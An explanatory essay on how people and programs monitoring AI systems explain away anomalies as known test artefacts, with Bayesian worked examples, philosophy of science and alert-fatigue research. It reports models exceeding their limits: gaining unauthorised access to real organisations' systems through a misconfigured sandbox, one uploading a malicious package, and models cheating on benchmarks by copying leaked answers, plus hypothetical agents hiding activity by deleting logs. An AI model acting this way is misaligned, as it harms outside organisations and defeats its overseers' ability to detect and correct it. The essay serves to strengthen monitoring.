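# How monitors of AI systems explain away unusual behaviour as known artefacts

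## What counts as an anomaly, an artefact and a dismissal

Companies that build AI models, and the outside bodies that test them, monitor the models by reading transcripts, logging network traffic, comparing scores and running programs over the records to look for trouble. Odd signals turn up constantly, and many come from the test equipment. The people who do this work learn the usual faults, and when a new signal looks like one of them, they often dismiss it for that reason.

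Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own by calling tools such as a command line. The agent runs in a sandbox, a set of machines with no route to the outside. During one run, the network log shows a connection to a server beyond the sandbox. A reviewer opens the alert, remembers that a firewall rule on that cluster failed twice last month, writes "known network misconfiguration" and closes the ticket.

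The connection is an anomaly, which is an output, action or measurement that departs from what the monitor expected of the model or its environment. A monitor is any person, team or program that watches a model's behaviour and decides what needs attention, including both the reviewer and the alerting software. An artefact is a signal that comes from the test, tools, infrastructure or measurement rather than from the model property of interest. The reviewer's note is a known-cause explanation, a claim that the anomaly has a harmless cause that somebody has already documented. The reviewer closed the ticket without testing that claim, which makes the closure a dismissal. It is a mistaken dismissal if the agent was looking for a way out, whether or not the firewall rule had failed again that day.

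The reviewer could have checked the agent's own commands, because a software installer that contacts its home server by default leaves different traces from an agent that tries one address after another. Reading the commands is therefore a discriminating test, a check whose result should differ depending on whether the known cause or a real problem produced the anomaly. The firewall log would have been less useful, because the connection needed an open route whether or not the agent intended it. The residual is the part of the anomaly that the known cause does not account for. In this case, it is why the agent made the connection, since the broken firewall rule explains only why the connection got through.

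### The path of a signal

A signal passes through detection, triage, a match to a known cause, closure and a record.

Detection depends on a baseline, the level or pattern of behaviour that a monitoring system treats as normal. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. A model scored lower than they expected, so they searched its transcripts for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry". They found that the model had refused to take steps it could perhaps have carried out. Reading further, they found other refusals whose wording the search had missed.

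Triage is the first sorting of signals into those to investigate and those to close. It is unavoidable because there is so much material. According to figures collected in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), a single evaluation run can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments that models read and write) per task, which nobody reads in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest using language models to pick out passages for human review. They also separate questions about the environment from questions about the AI system, and note that capability tests may have to address the environment first because its faults distort the measurement. That order makes sense for scoring, but it has a drawback for safety monitoring, because a reviewer who finds an environment fault has an acceptable explanation before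 anyone has asked about the model.

A reviewer may match the signal to a known artefact using a list of past incidents or somebody's memory. In the invented case, the record left after the ticket is closed is three words long. It omits the commands, the firewall log and the fact that the cause was a guess. The next reviewer who sees a similar connection will find a precedent for dismissing it. A team may even write a suppression rule, which makes the monitoring system automatically discard signals of a listed kind, so that nobody sees the next one. The alternative is to leave an open case, meaning an anomaly on record whose cause no test has yet established.

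### Artefacts that evaluators meet

Reviewers have good reason to suspect their measuring tools, because faulty graders are common in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in Python projects, and hidden tests decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task, pylint-4551, whose tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error and is scored the same as an incorrect one.

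Some tasks are impossible or nearly impossible as written. The description of sympy-18199 covers one defect, but the tests check fixes for three. OpenAI saw models fix the described defect and then fail.

Leaked answers inflate scores. OpenAI grew suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter that it did not state, yet the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) referred to the software version that introduced the parameter. In a simpler leak at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agents found a Cybench solution string left in a task's configuration file.

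A misconfigured sandbox can be dangerous or merely annoying. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes dangerous cases, in which the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines had it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an annoying one. The company's cluster shut down any container that briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and as many as 6% of tasks on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 failed from infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

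Serving bugs arise in the software between the trained model and the user. In August 2025, a fault on some of Anthropic's servers raised the probability of tokens that rarely fit the context, and a few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in March 2026 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in the company's coding product, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive to users.

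Sampling noise can also change what an agent does. Models choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead an agent to take a different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run, and they still varied at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness. Scores on single tasks can vary much more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

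In some simulated settings, evaluators ask agents to do things that would otherwise look unusual. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a known software vulnerability and prove it, for instance by knocking a server offline. Because a monitor expects the server to go down, a shortcut with the same result can look ordinary too. CAISI found that GPT-4o had taken such a shortcut, bringing a server down by flooding it with random data instead of using the vulnerability.

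### What the benchmark audits found

An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified gives an idea of how common such faults are. The company examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The auditors had picked tasks that a model struggled with, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

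OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, audited it too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). Any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag went uncounted. The faults were overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts, and tests too thin to catch incomplete fixes. The two reviews differed most on thin tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Careful reviewers with the code in front of them can still disagree about whether a task is broken.

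When a strong model fails one of these tasks, "broken task" is a reasonable first guess, though how far a familiar cause should lower suspicion of a real problem depends on more than how common the fault is. Passes deserve the same suspicion. The best models reach 80.3% on the public tasks, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little account for some of these passes, and copying may account for more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

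### A real artefact does not rule out a real problem

Showing that an artefact is present does not show that there is no real problem, yet closed tickets often contain evidence only of the artefact's presence. An artefact can be present without having caused the result. When Anthropic tripled the resource allowance on Terminal-Bench, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in the success rate stayed within noise. Most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway, so "infrastructure error" would have been an accurate label for those failures but a poor explanation of them. Mohl and colleagues make this distinction when they grade benchmark flaws. A clear flaw scores 2 if it does not seem to affect the evaluation's validity and 3 if it changes whether a task passes or fails.

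An artefact such as a loophole in a test may also give models an opportunity to cheat, but it cannot by itself explain why one model uses it more than another. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has its own benchmark, reran SWE-bench Multilingual after closing off the places where agents could look up answers. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 9.1 points and Opus 4.6's by less than one, although the same answers had been available to both. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar spread in cyber evaluations, where The Decoder gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, with no prompt to cheat. The institute does not use "cheating" to imply deceptive intent, but it attributes much of the behaviour to how developers trained the models.

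The clearest case is the sandbox with live internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All six had the same environment fault, but the models behaved differently. In each of its four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. The three scenarios differed, so this is not a controlled comparison of the models. A reviewer who labelled all six runs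 "known network misconfiguration" would have identified the fault correctly but missed that one model stopped when it concluded its target was real and another carried on.

### The four outcomes

Since an artefact and a real problem can occur together, the useful division is between cases with a real problem and cases without one.

| | Closed on an untested known cause | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
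| Artefact only | Correct dismissal: the team saves time | The team spends effort and confirms a harmless cause |
| Real problem, with or without an artefact | Mistaken dismissal: the problem continues | The team finds the problem and can act on it |

A busy monitoring team cannot investigate every alert as thoroughly as OpenAI audited 138 coding problems, which took six engineers per task. The team knows how many hours it lost on harmless signals. But correct and mistaken dismissals leave the same entry in the record, so it cannot count its mistakes unless someone reopens the tickets or the problem returns in a worse form.

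### Failing to notice, and hiding

A dismissal requires that a monitor saw a signal and decided that it needed no further investigation. The sandbox incidents were mostly failures to detect. The earliest dated from April 2026, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew of the open internet connection until a review in July. Anthropic began that review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing either. The remedy for failures to detect is to review more of the record, which does not fix dismissals because someone has already seen the signal. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

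The line is not always sharp. When users complained about Claude's answers in early August 2025, Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only after they became more frequent and persistent. Nobody had to match the early complaints to a particular fault, because they were within the baseline.

Concealment differs from dismissal in what the person knows. A reviewer who suspects the model but writes "misconfiguration" to keep a launch on schedule is hiding a signal, whereas the reviewer in the invented case believes the note. The two tickets may look identical, which is a good reason to record what someone checked as well as what they concluded. A model can also conceal things, for instance by deleting a log, and the monitor may then detect nothing.

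Research on dismissal is scattered across several fields. Safety engineers study warning signs that organisations came to accept, security operations teams deal with more alerts than they can read, and psychologists examine how people test an explanation they already favour. AI evaluators took up the subject more recently, and Dubois and colleagues observe that much of what evaluators know about analysing logs is still in blog posts and internal reports.

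## How far a known cause lowers the probability of a real problem

When either a harmless cause or a harmful one could have produced a signal, learning that the harmless one is present usually lowers the probability of the harmful one. Computer scientists call this explaining away, and it is why closing a ticket on a known cause can be reasonable. But the drop may be large or negligible, and in some cases the probability rises.

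Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983) illustrates the idea with the example of Mr Holmes. His neighbour phones to say she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. He remembers that an earthquake set it off last time. Driving home, he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away, which makes a burglary less likely. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so before the phone call the same report would not have changed the probability of a burglary.

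The reviewer remembered the firewall rule that failed last month, just as Holmes remembers the last earthquake. Such a memory is a reason to consider the cause, whereas the radio report is evidence that an earthquake happened this time. The reviewer never looked for similar evidence about the firewall rule.

Pearl devoted a section of *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) to explaining away. In *Explaining 'explaining away'* (1993), Wellman and Henrion identified the property that determines when it applies and when the opposite happens.

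### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a team runs an agent 10,000 times. A real problem, R, is present in 1% of the runs and an artefact, A, in 20%. These are the priors, the probabilities before anyone has seen a signal. R is equally common in runs with and without A, so the two are independent. The chance of a signal depends on which of them is present.

| What is present | Runs | Chance of a signal | Signals |
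|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | 20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| R only | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| A only | 1,980 | 0.5 | 990 |
| Neither | 7,920 | 0.001 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,089 |

Of the 1,089 runs that produce a signal, 91 contain a real problem, so the probability of a real problem given a signal is 8.4%. If the team checks for the artefact and finds it, the probability falls to 1.9%, because only 19 of the 1,009 signals with the artefact come from runs with a real problem. If the team checks and the artefact is absent, the probability rises to 90%, or 72 of the remaining 80 signals.

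Bayes' rule gives the same results. It multiplies the prior odds of R, here 1 to 99, by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the signal with R divided by its chance without R. When the artefact is present, the ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so the signal is only weak evidence of R. The ratio rises to 0.9/0.001, or 900, when the artefact is absent.

Even when the artefact is confirmed, the probability of a real problem stays slightly above its prior of 1%. It would return to 1% only if the artefact produced the signal every time, because the signal would then be equally likely with or without a real problem.

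A reviewer who assumes the artefact and closes the ticket is right about the artefact in 93% of signals, which makes the habit feel reliable. But the probability of R is still 8.4%, because assuming A is not evidence for A. The reviewer has also skipped a check that had a 7% chance of raising that probability to 90%.

Closing every signal in the batch as a known artefact misses all 91 real problems. A team that checks each signal for the artefact, and closes only those where it finds it, misses 19. The other 72 are among the 80 signals left unexplained, and the team can narrow the search to those 80 without examining the model's behaviour.

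Evidence for a known cause can also weaken later. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) gives the example of Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. After the sneeze, the probability of a cold is 52%. Harry then sees small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat, and the probability of a cold falls to about 27%. When he hears a small dog barking in the next room, it rises again to 44%, because the dog could have left the prints. Similarly, a monitoring team might close a case because an error in the firewall log points to a known cause, then learn that routine maintenance produces the same error. The case then deserves a second look, even though the team has learned nothing new about the model.

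### When explaining away applies

Henrion and Druzdzel give the exact condition. For two independent causes and a signal that has been observed, confirming A lowers the probability of R if and only if

P(signal | R and A) × P(signal | neither) < P(signal | R only) × P(signal | A only).

In the worked example, the left side is 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the condition holds easily. Wellman and Henrion call the underlying property product synergy, and explaining away requires it to be negative.

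It is always negative when each cause can produce the signal alone and neither changes how the other works. Engineers call this a noisy-OR, and the example is very nearly one. R fails to produce a signal 10% of the time and A fails 50% of the time, so when both are present, both fail 5% of the time. The probability of a signal is then 0.95, as in the table.

In many AI incidents, however, the signal appears only when both causes are present. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material may therefore have more reason to suspect an ignition source.

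Suppose that a permissions bug gives agents access to files they should not be able to touch, and that a few agents would delete those files if they could. A deletion appears in 90% of runs with both the bug and a destructive agent, and in 1% of all other runs for unrelated reasons. With the same priors as before, the probability that the agent is destructive is 16% after a deletion. If the team then confirms the bug, that probability rises to 48%, so the explanation "It was the known permissions bug" would be true but should increase the team's concern.

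The sandbox connection from the invented case lies between these patterns. If nothing can leave the sandbox unless the firewall rule has failed, both sides of the condition are zero. Confirming the failure should then not change the reviewer's suspicion, because the connection had already shown that a route was open. Confirmation would lower that suspicion only if the agent might otherwise have broken through a working firewall.

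An unrecorded cause can also reverse explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, construct a case with a third factor, X, that also affects the signal. Explaining away holds when X is present and when X is absent. But if X is unobserved and has a 50% chance of being present, the average chances of a signal are 0.99 with both causes, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.3 with neither. Since 0.99 × 0.3 (about 0.30) is greater than 0.5 × 0.5 (0.25), the condition for explaining away fails, and confirming one cause makes the other more likely. This reversal cannot happen with noisy-OR causes, so a team with good reason to think its causes act separately can ignore the complication.

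### When the artefact brings the problem about

The worked example also assumed that the artefact does not affect whether a real problem occurs. This may be false when the artefact is an impossible task, because an agent that cannot pass a broken test honestly may be more likely to search for a leaked answer or tamper with the grader.

Suppose R is present in 10% of runs with the artefact and 1% of runs without it, and everything else stays the same. Of the 2,000 runs with the artefact, 200 now contain a real problem, and 190 of these produce a signal. Another 900 signals come from the artefact alone. The runs without the artefact still produce 80 signals.

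The probability of a real problem is now 22% after a signal and 17% once the team has confirmed the artefact. Explaining away still lowers the probability, but a real problem is also present in about one in six cases with a confirmed artefact. The artefact is present for 190 of the 262 real problems that gave a signal, compared with 19 of 91 in the independent case. A team that closes every case with a confirmed artefact would therefore now miss most of the real problems that gave a signal.

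The problem can also cause the artefact, with the same effect on the arithmetic. An agent that interferes with its own logs may leave behind what looks like a logging fault, and a reviewer who matches it to last month's logging fault has mistaken a symptom for a cause. A team therefore needs to know how often the problem occurs when the artefact is present, which can't be read from the problem's overall rate, only 2.8% in this example.

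### Causes that fit everything, and causes that fit in part

"The sandbox was acting up" could explain a dropped connection, a missing file, a strange score or an unexpected login. Because it could explain so many things, it is easy to use but weak as an explanation for any one of them.

A cause that could produce many different signals is less likely to produce any particular one. In the worked example, the artefact produced this particular signal half the time. If it instead produced some signal half the time, and that signal was equally likely to be any of ten kinds, the chance of this one would be 5%. If the team then confirmed that the sandbox was faulty, R would be about 15%, compared with 1.9% for the artefact that specifically produces this signal. Vague causes are also hard to rule out. No log entry would show that the sandbox was not "acting up", so the team can never get the result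 that could have raised R to 90%.

Other explanations, such as the broken firewall rule, are specific but leave part of the signal unexplained. Suppose the log also shows that the agent tried several addresses one after another, a pattern that appears in 60% of runs with a real problem and 2% of runs without one, regardless of what the firewall was doing. Because the pattern is 30 times more likely if there is a real problem, it raises R from 1.9%, the value after the artefact was confirmed, to 37%. The reviewer who wrote "known network misconfiguration" applied the 1.9% to the whole signal, although it accounted for only the network part.

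### When a test is worth its cost

A probability of 1.9% sounds low enough to ignore. Whether it is depends on what a missed problem would cost.

A decisive test finds every real problem and never raises a false alarm. The team should run one when the probability of a real problem is greater than the work the test takes divided by the work lost if the problem is missed. If the test takes 10 hours and missing a problem would lose 1,000, the threshold is 1%.

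By that standard, the signal is still worth testing after the artefact is confirmed, because closing it then has an expected loss of about 19 hours. Closing it before anyone has checked for the artefact has an expected loss of 84 hours. If the artefact encourages the problem, the expected loss from closing the signal after confirmation is 174 hours.

The margin at 1.9% is thin, and tests are rarely decisive in practice. If the test finds only half of the real problems, the threshold doubles to 2% and the team should close the case. False alarms also raise the threshold, because someone has to investigate them.

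Checking for a known artefact can make a longer test unnecessary, but the check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the team does next. If the decisive test takes 50 hours, the threshold for running it is a 5% probability of a real problem. The team would test an unexplained signal, at 8.4%, but close one with a confirmed artefact, at 1.9%. Checking for the artefact first reduces the expected loss per signal from 50 hours to about 21, so the check is worth running if it takes less than 29 hours. With the 10-hour test, the check would save nothing, because the team should test the model whatever the result.

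There is a reasonable argument for stopping at the known cause. Wellman and Henrion found that explaining away justifies a form of Occam's razor, because a diagnostic program that has found one adequate cause can often drop combinations of causes from its search. Similarly, when Henrion and Druzdzel's program explains its conclusions in the sneezing example, it leaves out the possibility that Harry has both a cold and a cat allergy, because having both is so unlikely.

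A safety monitor makes the equivalent omission when it leaves out the possibility that a run has both an artefact and a real problem. Pruning by probability works well for finding the most likely diagnosis, but it ignores how much harm could come from missing a less likely one. Henrion and Druzdzel acknowledge that in medicine, an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve a place on the list ahead of more likely ones that matter less.

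### How much depends on the prior

All of these results assume a 1% prior for R, and a critic can fairly object that nobody knows the prior for a kind of model failure that has not happened before. Teams can estimate how often tests break or firewalls fail by counting past cases, but they have to guess the prior for a new kind of failure, and a team that wants to close the ticket can guess low.

The table repeats the calculation for independent causes with different priors.

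| Prior for R | After the signal | If the artefact is present | If the artefact is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 82% |
| 1% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 9.1% | 98% |

The objection is strongest against testing after the team has confirmed the artefact. With a 1% threshold, that test is worthwhile only if the prior is above about 0.53%, and few people could defend a guess that precise. Testing an unexplained signal is worthwhile for any prior above about 0.11%. Between those two values, the right decision depends entirely on whether the artefact is present, so a reviewer who assumes the answer is guessing whether to test. If the team has ruled the artefact out, a test is worthwhile for any prior above roughly 1 in 90,000.

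The loss from a missed problem is often as uncertain as the prior. If it is 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a confirmed artefact is worth following up even with a prior of 0.1%.

Measured rates are of limited help in setting the prior. Anthropic found six cases of unauthorised access in 141,006 runs, a rate of about 0.004%. With that as the prior, R would be 0.04% after a signal and 0.008% with a confirmed artefact. Both are below the 1% threshold, so the team could close the case either way. With the artefact ruled out, R would still reach 3.7%. But all six cases occurred in runs with an open internet connection, and the 0.004% is an average over runs with and without one. It therefore understates the risk in the runs with a connection, which are the ones where a reviewer would want to cite the fault as an excuse.

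A team's own tickets can mislead it in the same direction. If reviewers record every dismissed signal as an artefact, the artefact will look more common than it is. If its prior rises from 20% to 40%, the probability of a real problem after a signal falls from 8.4% to 4.4%, even though some of the extra recorded artefacts may be real problems that someone closed by mistake.

### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

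Philosophers of science encountered the reviewer's problem long before there were AI models to monitor. A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. It also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding conditions. The philosopher Gillies points out that if theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation that does not occur, then at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not show which.

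The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics in the early twentieth century. His example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, was Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but the experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem denied that this refuted the idea of light particles, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how matter acts on them. He thought physicists could, with enough effort, have built a particle theory that agreed with the result.

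A team that expects an agent to stay inside its sandbox is relying on the firewall, the logging software and the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. If the log shows a connection outside the sandbox, a team that trusts its model can always blame the firewall, the logging software or the prompt instead.

W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs. A person could hold on to any belief, "come what may", by changing enough of the others, and could even dismiss a conflicting experience as a hallucination. Quine did not think all such changes equally reasonable, and thought that people prefer to change as few beliefs as they can, and the least central ones. Accepting that "the firewall failed again" requires only a small change, whereas accepting that "the model is looking for a way out" would force a company to reconsider much more. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected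 to the radical conclusions that some writers drew from this, arguing that being able to save any belief does not show that the evidence never favours giving it up.

Probability offers a way to apportion the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for cases in which an observation refutes only the combination of a central belief h and an auxiliary assumption a:

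P(h | observation) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

If a team is 99% confident that its model behaves as intended and 80% confident that its test equipment works, an anomaly lowers its confidence in the model only to 95%. If it is 99% confident in both, its confidence in the model drops to just under 50%. If its confidence in the equipment is 99.9%, its confidence in the model drops from 99% to 9%. Gershman stresses that protecting a well-supported belief in this way is rational and need not involve wishful thinking. However, the result is only as accurate as the two starting figures, and a team with unreliable equipment will find it hard to learn anything bad about its model.

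According to Sober (2004), an answer to Duhem-Quine holism would have to show that evidence can affect a hypothesis differently from the auxiliary assumptions tested with it. In the worked example, the signal has this uneven effect, lowering confidence that there is no real problem from 99% to 92% and confidence that there is no artefact from 80% to 7%. But Sober points out that a Bayesian answer has to specify how probable each assumption is given the other, so it again depends on guesses about priors.

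Imre Lakatos described a research programme as having a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which researchers revise instead of the core when predictions fail. He considered a revision legitimate if it leads to new predictions and observations confirm some of them, but not if it only removes the conflict that prompted it.

An explanation that was right for one anomaly can be wrong for a similar one, as happened in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier then used the same known cause to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. Einstein's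 general theory of relativity later explained the discrepancy.

By Lakatos's standard, "the firewall rule failed again" is an acceptable explanation if it leads to predictions beyond the alert that prompted it, and someone confirms them. For example, other machines on the same cluster should have had open routes during the same hours. Recording the explanation in a ticket without checking those machines does not meet the standard.

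Lakatos called the probabilistic approach a degenerating programme. Hartmann (2024) replies that this is wrong of contemporary Bayesian work, though he grants that its progress has not been mainly in reconstructing the history of science. In practice, both Lakatos's approach and the Bayesian one require the reviewer to find out whether the known cause was present.

Lakatos's criterion also has a weakness. Mayo (1996) reports in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos conceded that people can defend any hard core "progressively" by blaming suitable auxiliary assumptions. Test equipment has so many faults that a team convinced that its model behaves well could keep finding new ones and confirm each with a successful prediction.

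## Why human reviewers settle on a familiar cause

A reviewer's decision usually depends on what earlier alerts turned out to be, how much time the reviewer has, and whether the first explanation that comes to mind seems to fit, rather than on calculating probabilities like these. Psychologists have studied parts of this behaviour in experiments on alarms and on searches for rare objects. Other evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computer network for intrusions. Like the reviewer who closed the sandbox ticket, a SOC analyst has to decide whether an odd signal has a harmless cause while more signals are waiting. But SOC analysts read network alerts, not AI transcripts, so their error rates may not carry over to reviewers of AI systems.

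### How few alerts matter

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined about 115.6 million network alerts from the security operations centre (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, dating from April 2018 to July 2022. For the last 578 days of data, they worked out as far as they could why each alert had fired.

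| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that fires correctly on behaviour with a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert may fire when the centre scans its own machines for weaknesses, because the scan looks like an attacker's. A benign trigger is not quite an artefact, because the behaviour really happened. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is an agent that knocks a server offline because the exercise required it.

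The 0.01% depends heavily on a single attack. Only three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts, and one of them produced 1,101. Without that attack, the share of alerts caused by attacks would fall from about one in 13,000 to one in 1.1 million. An attack that triggers many alerts therefore raises the apparent value of an alert far more than an attack that triggers few.

The volume of alerts also limits how carefully anyone can look at each one. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of them, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds for each alert. Giving each one five minutes would take 143 people. Investigations of real attacks lasted 53 days on average in the 28 cases with usable dates, and the longest took 253.

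Nobody can calculate from these figures how many closures were mistaken. The researchers reviewed the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts and counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence, sometimes after asking users or administrators about their activity. They still could not explain 3.4 million alerts. Most of these may be harmless, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some could be attacks the SOC missed.

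The data also come from one research centre with an unusually open network, where legitimate users connect from all over the world. A company with a strict firewall would probably see a different mixture. The researchers had only the network alerts, not alerts from software on individual machines.

### Answering alarms that are usually false

When most alarms are false, people answer fewer of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of their subjects responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all alarms or none.

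Matching is usually a poor strategy when real and false alarms look the same, even though it seems like a sensible compromise. Suppose 10 of every 100 alarms are real and nobody can tell which without checking. Someone who matches will check 10 alarms and, on average, find one real problem and miss nine. The table gives the expected loss from each strategy, counting each check as 1.

| Strategy | If a missed problem costs 100 | If a missed problem costs 5 |
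|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Check 10 at random | 910 | 55 |
| Check none | 1,000 | 50 |

The reviewer should check every alarm if missing a real problem would do serious harm, and none if it would do little harm. Every alarm has the same chance of being real, so a reason to check one is a reason to check them all. Matching the share of alarms checked to the share that are real is therefore never better than both checking everything and checking nothing.

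A reviewer who checks 10% of alerts may be picking the ones that look most suspicious. That can work well if the alerts that look suspicious tend to be real problems. But if the reviewer mainly finds unfamiliar alerts suspicious, they will skip a real problem that resembles a common fault.

Workplace incentives also affect how reviewers respond to alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) cites earlier research showing that some security operations centres (SOCs) judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick explanations. But the paper's own interviews also found the opposite pressure. SOCs that monitor outside customers' networks may face fines or look incompetent if they miss something, and one engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm, so they reported a lot. Whether frequent false alarms make reviewers dismissive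 therefore depends largely on whether they would suffer more from a missed problem or from an unnecessary report.

### Missing rare targets

Rarity also makes people worse at finding things they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in an image made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

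Training does not remove the problem. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that professional screeners missed rare targets too. The news item *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

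A threat that comes in many forms may be even harder to find, because each form is rarer than the threat as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks players adjusted their search to how often each item appeared and gave low priority to the rarest. People who review AI agents may have a similar difficulty, because agents can misbehave in many ways and a reviewer may never have seen most of them.

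Psychologists disagree about what causes these misses, and the answer affects how far the experiments apply to dismissal. If a reviewer's attention drifts and they never take in the line that matters, they have failed to detect it rather than dismissed it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues favour this explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). They tested 60 people from the general population, with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials.

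Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives a different account, in which people who rarely see a target require more evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner when they have not found one. This is closer to what happens when a reviewer dismisses unusual behaviour. A reviewer who requires more evidence might notice the connection from the sandbox but decide that it was not enough to report. One who stops searching early might find the firewall error and close the ticket before reading the agent's commands.

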